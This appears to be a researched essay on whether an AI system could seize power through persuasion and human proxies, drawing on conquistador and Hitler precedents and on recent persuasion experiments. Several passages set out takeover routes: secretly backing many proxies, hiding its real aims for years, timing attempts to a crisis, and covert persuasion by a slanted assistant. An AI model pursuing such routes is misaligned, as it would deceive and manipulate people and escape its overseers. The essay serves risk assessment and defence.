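*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), draws on the European conquests of the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, took the emperor hostage, and later had to fight his way out with heavy losses. In May 1521 he came back with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, and won. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with 168 soldiers, got close to the Inca emperor by promising that he came in peace, then kidnapped him and gave orders through him for months. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and by 1513 he had carried out a Portuguese plan to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean.

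All of these men used force as well as words, and steel, horses and gunpowder helped them kill a great many people. But Kokotajlo thinks their technical lead was too small to explain the results. Suppose Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it expertly and gone home. Kokotajlo doubts they would have conquered Mexico, even though they knew the country far better than he did. He suspects the missing factor was skill in strategy and diplomacy, which the Europeans had gained through practice. The Portuguese, for example, had been taking ports around Africa for more than a century. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he describes conquest as a largely diplomatic process in which each victory brings in allies for the next battle.

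He concludes that an edge over its opponents like the one Cortés had might be enough for an AI system, without miraculous weapons or the power to persuade anyone of anything. He imagines a war between two groups of people, one of which has AI advisers. That side wins, and by the end the advisers are giving the orders.

Several readers, including Matthew Barnett, objected that disease was mainly responsible for the conquests. Smallpox had killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his heir a few years before Pizarro arrived, and two surviving sons then fought a civil war over the throne. Kokotajlo responded by limiting his claim to "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew the caveat after reading three long history books. The population figures support him, since even if an epidemic had killed nine tenths of an empire of five million, 500 Spaniards would still have faced a thousand people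 each. But an epidemic that kills the ruler, his heir and many of the officers does damage beyond the deaths themselves, because the survivors no longer know whom to obey. Afonso's case answers the objection better because he had no help from plague or civil war, though he only wanted ports. The caveat still seems worth keeping for Mexico and Peru.

Historians have a more basic objection, that the Spaniards may not have been in charge. In *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán*, a 2021 essay for Oxford University Press, the historian Matthew Restall writes that Spaniards made up less than 1% of the besieging army. Most of the rest were Nahuas, like the Aztecs themselves, and had their own reasons for being there. When the defenders captured 68 Spaniards in June 1521 and executed them on top of the main temple, tens of thousands of these allies went home. They came back in July,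 once the defenders were in retreat. After the city fell, the powers best placed to dominate the region were two local city-states, Tetzcoco and Tlaxcala, and the wars of conquest went on until 1547. Restall traces the story of an astonishing Spanish feat to the conquerors' self-promoting accounts.

*When Montezuma Met Cortés*, Jorge Cañizares-Esguerra's 2019 review of Restall's book of the same name, describes an even larger reversal. In Restall's telling, the Tlaxcalans chose the Spaniards' route to the Aztec capital, including a detour to Cholula. The Tlaxcalans organised a massacre there of the city's lords, who had recently left an alliance with Tlaxcala and joined the Aztecs. Cortés later claimed that he had ordered the massacre to forestall a plot. He had been an unremarkable follower before 1519, and his later expeditions to Honduras and California went badly.

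Kokotajlo had partly anticipated this. He wrote that if the conquerors had no advantage in cunning, his conclusion becomes stronger, because even less gifted outsiders could win. That is true of the bare claim that a small group can end up ruling a large one, since the Spaniards did eventually break their treaties and subject their allies. But if they succeeded because of an existing feud, anyone hoping to repeat their success would need to find a similar feud, and cleverness would not be enough. The revised history is still not very comforting about AI, because the Tlaxcalans had good reason to think they were using the Spaniards, and a political faction that took on an AI adviser would probably think the same.

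### Hitler and the Depression

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, the post about a system that works through human proxies, relies on the more recent examples of Bonaparte, Lenin and Hitler. Hitler's case is useful because researchers have measured the effect of his speeches. His party won less than 3% of the vote in 1928 and more than 37% in July 1932. Between those elections, he campaigned on a scale unprecedented in Germany.

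Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, gathered records of 455 of Hitler's public appearances between March 1927 and March 1933, with a total attendance of at least 4.5 million. They matched places he visited with places that were about equally likely to get a visit but did not, and compared how the Nazi vote changed in each from one election to the next. Most of the differences were within one percentage point of the eligible population, and hardly any were statistically distinguishable from zero. The only clear gain came in the presidential runoff of April 1932, which Hitler lost. The government had cut that campaign to six days, and Hitler chartered a plane and spoke 21 times.

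The method detects only a visit's local effect on the vote. If Hitler's fame raised the Nazi vote by the same amount everywhere, comparing visited and unvisited places would not reveal it. Selb and Munzert also point out that the speeches may have helped raise money and recruit members.

Other Nazi propaganda did have a measurable effect. In *Going Viral*, Caprettini, Caesmann and colleagues (2025) studied two marches through Hamburg in April 1932, using results from 622 voting precincts. The Nazi vote share rose by almost two percentage points more along the route than in the least exposed areas. Support fell in some precincts on the route and rose sharply in others. It also spread to neighbourhoods off the route whose residents mixed with people living along it. Caprettini and colleagues inferred who mixed with whom from death records of the 1918 influenza epidemic, assuming that flu and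 opinions both spread through personal contact. This indirect spread accounted for up to half of the total effect.

A two-point effect is large for a march but small compared with a 34-point national rise. In a press release from the Hertie School, where Munzert taught, the researchers judged that Hitler's oratory mattered less than the crisis around him. By 1932 nearly six million Germans were out of work and no democratic coalition could form a majority.

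Hitler became chancellor by appointment rather than by popular vote. The Nazi vote fell in November 1932, and by December many observers thought the party would never govern. In late January, conservative advisers who expected to control Hitler persuaded the elderly President Hindenburg to appoint him. Once in office, the Nazis used the police to crush the opposition. The appointment depended on a few people, and Hitler could benefit from their mistake because millions had voted for him.

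Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on AI risk, adds a limit on what such a leader can persuade people to want. Hitler's programme grew out of a sense of national humiliation that his audiences shared. If he had wanted the country to devote itself to making paperclips, no amount of skill would have persuaded the Germans. Nintil allows that he could have taken power on the popular programme and then switched to paperclips. An AI system with unusual aims would presumably have to do the same, which would mean hiding its real purpose for years from the people helping it.

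### Founders who only wrote

People could see Hitler and Cortés in person and judge their character. An AI system would start without a body or a reputation, so a closer precedent is someone who built a following through text alone, as Satoshi Nakamoto did. Someone using that name published the design for Bitcoin on a cryptography mailing list in 2008, released the software a few months later, recruited volunteers through emails and forum posts, and withdrew in 2011, leaving others to run the project.

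Nakamoto had the unusual advantage that nobody had to take the author's word for anything. Programmers could read the code, and early users stood to gain if more people joined. A stranger who asks for obedience or secrecy has a much harder job. The case shows that a pseudonymous writer can start something very large, but because Nakamoto gave up control early, it provides little evidence about whether such a person can steer it.

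Nintil gives two more examples. The founder of OlympusDAO, a cryptocurrency project once worth more than a billion dollars, is known only as "Zeus", and QAnon, the American conspiracy movement, grew from anonymous posts. Nintil thinks that QAnon took off because certain ideas happened to appear in the right context, and that even a superintelligent author probably could not have predicted the posts' effect. But it thinks an AI system could launch many cryptocurrency schemes at once and profit from whichever caught on. This approach works better for raising money, where any success will do, than for building a movement with a particular purpose.

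### Forty percent a decade

Religions are the clearest examples of large followings that began with very few people and almost no resources. In *The Rise of Christianity*, the sociologist Rodney Stark proposed that there were 1,000 Christians in the year 40 and that their number grew by 40% per decade. After *t* decades there would then be 1,000 × 1.4ᵗ. The blog post *What will revival look like?*, on Psephizo, reproduces the results, with shares based on a Roman Empire of 60 million people:

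| Year | Christians | Share of the empire |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,000 | 0.0017% |
| 100 | 7,530 | 0.013% |
| 200 | 217,795 | 0.36% |
| 250 | 1,171,356 | 1.9% |
| 300 | 6,299,832 | 10.5% |
| 350 | 33,882,008 | 56.5% |

On Stark's figures, a congregation of 30 needed a net gain of only one member a year to sustain such growth. Older accounts assumed that it required miracles or mass conversions, as the Astral Codex Ten review of Stark's book explains. People convert other people, so each convert makes the remaining unbelievers more likely to meet a Christian. Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history, compares this process to a chemical reaction that speeds itself up.

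The table's figures are estimates from a growth model. Stark guessed the starting number, and 40% per decade is roughly the rate needed to reach the six million Christians that some historians tentatively suggest for the year 300. In *Playing with the numbers of Christians*, the biblical scholar Bart Ehrman prefers to start with about 20 followers, which requires growth of 56% per decade to reach six million by 312. In *How many early Christians were there and when*, he also sees problems with assuming a constant rate, but he considers 40% itself plausible because the Mormon church grew that fast for most of its history.

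On any of these figures, conversion could reach a whole empire, but it took centuries. After 160 years of growth at Stark's rate, only about one person in 275 was a Christian, and everyone who had known the founder was long dead. To grow from 1,000 to 34 million in ten years, a following would have to nearly triple every year. An AI system that can talk to millions of people at once might gain followers faster than missionaries travelling on foot. It would need to, because developers often replace a model within a year or two.

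The last row of the table, for the year 350, is also poor evidence for influence without force, because emperors had supported Christianity since Constantine converted in 312. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* concedes that adults are hard to convert, and that religions have mostly grown through high birth rates, conquest and adoption by the state.

### The attempts nobody remembers

These cases are all successes. Historians write about people who founded empires and religions, and seldom about the much larger number who tried and failed. This survivorship bias makes it impossible to estimate the odds of success from these cases alone. Suppose historians could name 20 people who rose from obscurity to rule a great power. They would have the same 20 names whether 200 people had tried, making the odds one in ten, or two million had, making them one in 100,000.

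Kokotajlo answers the charge of cherry-picking by noting that his three conquerors came from one small region within a few decades, which he thinks rules out coincidence. He had also guessed from Cortés and Pizarro that there would be a third case, then went looking and found Afonso, whom he had never heard of. This is decent evidence that the first two were not a fluke, but a search for successes won't turn up failures. When someone at his talk asked about conquistadors who failed, Kokotajlo said that perhaps six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little, and starved or met a similar end, as Cortés and Pizarro nearly did. He did not know how many had failed in the rest of the world.

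Most attempts will also probably fail if power is close to an efficient market, as the friend in *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* believes. In that case, rivals have already taken the easy opportunities and will resist anyone who finds a new one.

Germany offers evidence of this resistance and of how it can fail. Hitler gave an inflammatory speech in Munich in February 1925, soon after his release from prison. Within two weeks Bavaria had banned him from speaking in public, and many other German states did the same. Attendance at Nazi meetings fell, and the party did badly in state elections. By March 1927 the resistance had made the party look so weak that Bavaria lifted its ban.

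The post's author accepts that there has been something like an efficient market for power, but says it has not withstood political geniuses in hard times. The author also expects AI to cause hard times, for instance through mass unemployment. The claim about political geniuses seems a reasonable reading of the German case, but it makes a would-be leader's opportunity depend on events the leader may not control, even if, as the author argues, a capable agitator can help to destabilise a country.

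### Backing a thousand people at once

The author's other reply is that an AI system could back many human proxies at once. The strength of this reply depends on what happens when someone discovers one proxy. The arithmetic below shows this with illustrative probabilities, since nobody knows the real ones.

Suppose someone backs 1,000 people who each try the same route to power, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of success. The chance that all of them fail is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

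Now suppose that the attempts run one after another and that each also has a 5% chance of exposing the scheme, which ends it. On average, exposure comes at about the twentieth attempt. Twenty attempts at 0.1% each give only about a 2% chance of success, and planning another 980 makes almost no difference because the scheme will almost never last that long. Starting all 1,000 together is even worse if exposure comes before any attempt can succeed, because the chance that none of them exposes the scheme is 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰, which is practically zero.

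If exposure ends only that attempt, however, the overall chance of success is still about 61%. The 5% risk is therefore a serious obstacle only if investigators can get from one proxy to the rest. Voters who learn that one politician has a secret backer do not usually turn against every other politician. But proxies of the same AI system might share payment channels, computing providers or habits of phrasing, and any proxy could go to the police. Looking for these links would help anyone defending against such a scheme.

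The attempts might also depend on the same crisis. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a severe depression, that each attempt has a 1% chance of success if one happens, and that all attempts fail without one. Each attempt still has a 0.1% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success is now only about 10%, because all 1,000 proxies fail if there is no depression. A system that could wait for the depression before starting would have a much better chance of success, provided nobody exposed it or shut it down in the meantime.

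### What a precedent can establish

One well-documented case is enough to show that a person can gain great power mainly through other people's soldiers, votes or money. That is all a critic needs to argue that a developer has left out a possible route to harm. Predicting that an AI system will probably take over a country by persuasion also requires showing how often such attempts succeed, and that an equally skilful person could do the same in a quiet decade. The historical record doesn't establish either.

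But a developer can't use the gaps in the record to dismiss the danger either. In the hypothetical safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched, the chance of a catastrophe had to stay below one in ten million per year. When *n* independent attempts have all failed, one can be 95% confident that the chance of success per attempt is below about 3/*n*. Getting that bound below one in ten million would take about 30 million recorded attempts, all of them failures. No such record exists, and the known history includes successes. To rule out this route to harm, a developer would need evidence about its own system, such as whom it can reach, for how long, and how often people do what it asks. Experiments can measure how often people comply because they record the failures that are missing from the historical record.

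## Controlled experiments on persuasion in conversation

Participants in a typical controlled experiment on persuasion are mostly people who take online surveys for pay. They first rate how much they agree with a statement, such as a proposed government policy, often on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each of them to chat with an AI system that argues for the policy, chat with a person who argues for it, or chat about something unrelated. Afterwards they rate the statement again. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average beforehand, so a large difference between them afterwards almost certainly comes from the conversations.

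Suppose the people who talked to the AI end up at 62 on average, and those who had the unrelated chat (the control group) at 50. The effect is 12 percentage points. Everyone may have moved a little, or a few people a long way, so this doesn't mean that 12% of people changed sides. To compare studies with different scales, some researchers divide the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers are spread. If the standard deviation were 25 points, the effect would be about half a standard deviation.

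### Rough parity, then a clear lead

The studies published up to early 2025 suggested that language models and people were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that compared the two directly, with 17,422 participants in all. The models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, or half a point on the scale above, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

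Results varied between the studies by much more than chance would explain, and the oldest study used GPT-3. Seven of the twelve comparisons involved a single written message instead of a conversation. When Hölbling and colleagues put model, topic and format into one analysis, conversation did far better than single messages. But in the same analysis, the GPT-3 family was more persuasive than the GPT-4 family, which is hard to believe, and the researchers warn that twelve results are too few for so many comparisons.

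*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) provides better evidence on how format affects persuasion. It tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Two of the models were 41% and 52% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message. The older comparisons had therefore mostly tested AI systems in their weaker format.

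In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then set newer models against much stronger human opponents. They ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade, and registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick whichever analysis looks best. The first three experiments covered ten British policy questions. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes and six exchanges, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. They used AI systems from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and instructed them to argue mainly by providing information.

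The weakest human opponents were 132 ordinary online workers. Another 87 had qualified through a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They voted on which policy positions to argue, spent about eight paid hours on research and practised on real participants. The best could win £1,000, plus bonuses based on how they did relative to the AI. The other 19 opponents were canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically each had about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

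| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on attitudes (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the coached debaters with the AI systems in the same experiment, while the other rows use the AI average across three experiments. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% for the human groups.

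No individual person did better than the AI average either. The highest estimate for any of the 275 people in the first two experiments was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI. These estimates are rough because most people had only 8 to 25 conversations, and the statistical method pulls them towards the group average. Even without that adjustment, no more people appeared to beat the AI than would be expected by chance.

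The debaters also barely differed in skill. The best estimate of the spread among them was zero, even though some were world champions and others had only reached a semi-final. Either extra skill stops helping at that level, or a short typed chat doesn't reveal it. If the format hides the difference between a good debater and a champion, it is probably a poor test of whatever set apart Zhou Enlai or Bill Clinton, Linch's examples of the human peak.

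After the first experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, practise against the AI that had beaten them, and look up what it would have said in their place at any point. After the coaching, they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their effect on attitudes rose by only about one point, which may have been due to chance.

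The debaters' replies had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds, while the AI's had averaged 294 words and taken under a second. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, give or take 1.7.

The tie matters more than the lead for the argument from human precedent, because the ability premise requires only that AI match the people concerned. A system that ties with coached champions while writing at their speed meets that requirement for short typed arguments about policy. The AI system might lose much of its advantage in an exchange of emails over several days, when a human expert has time to write long, well-researched messages.

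### From opinions to actions

Participants can change a rating on a scale without giving anything up, so in their fourth experiment Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave each person a £1 bonus, any part of which they could donate to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control conversation, the AI raised 21 pence more per person and the canvassers about 7 pence more. Most of the AI's advantage came from larger gifts, since the share of people who gave anything was only six percentage points higher.

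The difference of nearly 15 pence between AI and canvassers is well supported. The headline ratio of more than three to one is less certain, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Linch also objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may not generalise to real donations. Participants had only just received the money, and canvassers do not usually work by typing into a chat window.

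Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether AI systems could persuade people to sign petitions. They recruited 14,779 British adults for conversations about eight causes at a time, including electoral reform, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. The researchers instructed the AI systems to get signatures without revealing that this was their purpose. After conversations averaging seven minutes, the signing rate was 12.8 percentage points higher than in the control group in the first experiment, and 19.7 points higher in the second.

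The AI's effect on people's opinions was only weakly correlated with its effect on whether they signed (0.05 across 15 versions of the AI in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second). These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because all eight strategies raised signing by similar amounts (16 to 24 points), and noise can easily hide a relationship in so narrow a range. Still, giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the least effective of the eight strategies at getting them to sign. A prompt that let the AI mix all the strategies produced the most signatures, and getting people to plan when and how they would act also worked well.

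Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who had. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues compare this to the difference between persuading voters and mobilising them. Founding a movement depends heavily on mobilising, because the founder has to get sympathisers to act. But signing a petition is a very small act, and the experiments do not show that the same people would have given up an evening or risked their jobs.

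The effects also fade. In September 2026 Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again, in most cases about ten months after the policy conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. One conversation can get a signature or a small payment on the day, but anyone who needs lasting support would have to keep talking to the people they persuaded.

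### Firm opinions and loose ones

AI systems have moved people much less when the subject was a famous politician. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a *Nature* study in which Lin and colleagues had an AI argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 American election. The conversations moved support by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. Roughly a third of the shift remained a month later. The 2,306 participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's press release on the study, *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

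The AI had more influence on people who opposed its candidate. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* that the pro-Harris version moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, about four times the average effect of campaign advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. But David Rand, one of the study's leaders, told Scientific American that a couple of points was "not a huge effect". Political advertisements are easy to outperform because they last a minute at most and viewers cannot ask questions.

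When the researchers ran a similar experiment in Massachusetts on a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect reached double figures, probably because Americans had heard about Trump for years but few had thought much about psychedelics. The British experiments partly fit this explanation, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. This is somewhat reassuring about overseers and gatekeepers who know their subject well, but the gap is small, and the participants who "knew more" were still members of the public rather than specialists.

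### Many claims, some of them false

AI systems seem to persuade largely by making many checkable claims. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told the models to use one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Telling them to provide facts and evidence worked best, and was 27% more effective than just telling them to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

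The experiments comparing AI with human experts support the same conclusion. Limiting the AI to human length and speed cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the human and AI groups in the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect. After Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues controlled for the number of claims, they could no longer detect any separate advantage to being an AI. The human persuaders said they had relied mainly on stories, shared values or open questions in 71% of their conversations, and these conversations were no more effective than the ones based on facts.

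This explanation is plausible but not proven. The handicap changed both the AI's speed and the length of its messages, and participants also rated the slower AI as less enjoyable, less understanding and more human, so it may have lost more than facts. UBC's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025), an interview about another study, mentions that GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two from a human persuader, but also that it gave practical help, such as naming vegan brands, and exchanged more pleasantries.

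Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues checked 466,769 claims made by the models, mostly using another AI system, and rated 81% of them accurate. The methods that made models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate. For example, 62% of the claims from a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was told to rely on information, compared with 78% under other strategies. But the falsehoods look like a by-product of these methods. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive.

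Participants did not filter out the falsehoods. In the later experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants thought the persuader had lied. Thirty-seven claims in 14 minutes is more than two a minute, which is too fast for anyone to check while also holding a conversation. Such a conversation can get around someone's judgement without a deliberate lie, so it falls in the grey area between persuasion and manipulation.

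### Size, training and personal data

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that a model's size increases its persuasiveness, but less than the training that follows. This matters because if persuasiveness came mainly from size, only companies with enormous computing power could produce very persuasive systems. Each tenfold increase in the computation used to build a model made it about 1.6 points more persuasive. At that rate, a developer would need about 160 times as much computation to gain 3.5 points, which was the difference between two versions of GPT-4o that were apparently equal in size but had different later training.

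They also built a cheap way to make a chatbot more persuasive. Using more than 56,000 earlier conversations, they trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change the listener's view. The chatbot then drafted at least twelve replies at each turn, and the second model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The gain averaged only 0.6 points on commercial models, which had already had much more training.

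This bears directly on capability-based safety arguments, because a developer may test a model, find it only mildly persuasive and release it, and someone else can then make it considerably more persuasive using past conversations. Buhl and colleagues' sketch includes an allowance for extra training, which would make sense for persuasion too, especially when anyone can download the model.

Personal data has helped less than many people feared. The strongest evidence that it helps comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), in which 900 people debated either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent and the two sides were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. When debating universal basic income, for instance, it described the policy to Republicans as a way to boost growth and to Democrats as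 a way to reduce inequality, according to PsyPost's *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality*.

Other researchers have found much smaller benefits from personalisation. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one. In the far larger *Science* study, personalisation added 0.4 points on average, and none of the three methods the researchers used added more than one point.

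But the personal data in that study were only a participant's initial opinion, a short explanation of it and some basic facts such as age, gender and party. We would not say that a human persuader with only that information knew the person. An AI assistant that has handled someone's email for a year has information about whom they trust, what worries them and which arguments have worked on them before. The results are good evidence that a few demographic facts don't make AI irresistible, but we can learn little from them about how persuasive such an assistant would be.

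### Arguing less with a machine

People may also be easier to persuade when they think they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and S. Jung in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some were told that their partner was an AI and others that it was another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies, instructed to argue for the opposite of the participant's view. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

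Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in trying to convince an AI. In pilot studies, many participants said that an AI cannot really hold an opinion, or that its position is fixed in advance. People who argue with a human strengthen their own view by coming up with reasons for it. People arguing with an AI used "but" and "however" less often and gave fewer reasons to defend their view.

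Three variations support this account. The AI label lost much of its advantage when Tomaino told participants that the AI could be persuaded, and also when he gave them the explicit goal of persuading it. The advantage disappeared when participants read a message they could not reply to. If people simply trusted machines more, the label should have helped there too.

The beliefs these participants described are close to the tool view. People who hold it may be less inclined to argue with an AI system, and so more likely to end up agreeing with it. That would make the tool view slightly hazardous even if it were correct, because the system's output could still be wrong or serve the purposes of whoever wrote its instructions. This is an inference from people's reasons for not arguing, since Tomaino did not compare people who hold the tool view with those who hold the agent view.

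The same mechanism may have contributed to the AI's lead over human experts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues did not tell participants who their partner was, but a 294-word reply in under a second strongly suggests an AI. Slowing the AI down made it less informative, but also made it seem more human. If participants then argued back more, some of the lost persuasion would be due to their resistance rather than to the missing facts.

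Evidence from other experiments is mixed. In the debates that Salvi and colleagues ran, people who believed their opponent was an AI changed their opinions more, but they had formed that belief themselves and may have found it easier to concede once they had decided they were debating a machine. By contrast, PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes a study in which an AI weakened conspiracy beliefs about equally whether or not people knew it was an AI. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* shows that, in an experiment, ChatGPT was less effective at correcting economic misconceptions when people saw it as partisan. People may be more receptive to an AI mainly when the subject matters little to them and they think the AI is impartial.

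The result about goals is mildly encouraging for overseers because it suggests that people can recover their resistance to persuasion if arguing is part of their task, but that may not be enough. MIT Sloan describes a study in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group tried to check a language model's recommendations by challenging them. The model defended its original answer more strongly the more they pushed. Someone who checks an AI's work by debating it is in the kind of conversation where AI systems did best against human experts. Checking the claims outside the conversation avoids that problem but takes longer.

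### Fourteen minutes with a stranger

Most of these experiments pair two strangers for a few minutes, but gaining influence over a colleague or a minister usually takes longer. A persuader with several weeks could do favours, learn what the other person wants, and wait until they are tired or under pressure. The other person would also have time to check facts, ask friends and notice a pattern. Single-session experiments leave out the advantages that time gives each person, so it is hard to say whether they overstate or understate what an AI system could do.

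Researchers have begun to study longer contact with AI. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, Gausen (2025) describes studies that followed people as they used AI companions over time. Some came to want more of the AI's company while enjoying it less, and a system that was moderately relationship-seeking produced stronger attachment than one that pushed harder. Attachment keeps people coming back, even if it doesn't necessarily make them obey, and that matters if the effect of a single conversation mostly wears off within months.

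But repetition doesn't always work. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) describes people who kept their initial convictions even after repeated exposure to an AI's arguments. Those who changed their opinions tended to trust language models more and to be more agreeable and outgoing. An average effect of a few points can therefore hide a minority whose opinions change a lot, and a system that needed only one willing helper could focus on them.

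The participants also had no reason to be wary. Agreeing with a policy on a survey would not harm them, whereas a software maintainer who gives publishing rights to the wrong person may do lasting damage. People with something to lose might be much harder to persuade. On the other hand, Linch notes that practical and ethical limits stop researchers from eliciting everything a model can do. An experimenter can't let an AI blackmail a participant or pretend for months to be their friend. Developers have also usually released stronger models by the time a study appears.

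In all of these experiments, the researchers told the AI which opinion to promote or which petition to get signed, and usually how to do it. The AI did not decide that it needed an ally, work out who would be useful or choose when to approach them. The experiments therefore did not test the planning that Cortés or a company founder needed, and a persuader who wins every conversation may still pick the wrong people to talk to. The results support part of the ability premise but provide no evidence about the motive premise.

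The researchers also recruited the participants and paid them to take part. Outside an experiment, people can ignore the message or close the window after the first paragraph. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found so little difference between strategies for getting signatures that they suspect the main obstacle is getting people into the conversation.

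## Field trials and campaigns: does the effect survive outside the laboratory?

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how hard it is to get people into that conversation. In this field experiment, run in the summer of 2026, participants received an AI assistant for everyday use and chose what to talk about.

### Eight weeks with a slanted assistant

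The researchers emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. The assistant worked much like ChatGPT, and people could bring over their preferences from an assistant they already used. After a four-week practice period, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups. In one group of 1,422 people, the assistant now had a hidden instruction to argue against each person's view of universal basic income (regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. It could raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two. The other two groups kept the ordinary assistant for the full eight weeks. At the end, the 632 people in one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

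Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it relates to everyday subjects such as jobs and money. The table compares the two kinds of persuasion.

| | Covert, over eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
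| Typical number of words about basic income per persuasive conversation | 54 | 212 |

The one-point change in support is not distinguishable from zero, and the covert effect only barely is. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into a persuasive conversation. A company that wanted a bigger effect would have to argue more openly, which regulators and customers would notice more easily.

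*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) splits persuasion into two steps. People have to receive a message and then accept it. The covert assistant had trouble with both. After five weeks, only a third of the group had been in a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added an economic news story and some suggested topics to everyone's home page, which raised the figure to 60%. Even so, the subject came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

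In the trial, being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the assistant argue its side at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives a rough estimate of 0.07 standard deviations for the people it reached. One open conversation had about five times that effect. The shortage of conversations therefore explains a factor of about two in the tenfold gap, and something else must explain the remaining factor of five.

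This is probably partly because a passing remark is weaker than a sustained argument. Repeating the remark did not seem to help. People whose earlier chats had the most openings for the argument heard it more than twice as often as those whose chats had the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

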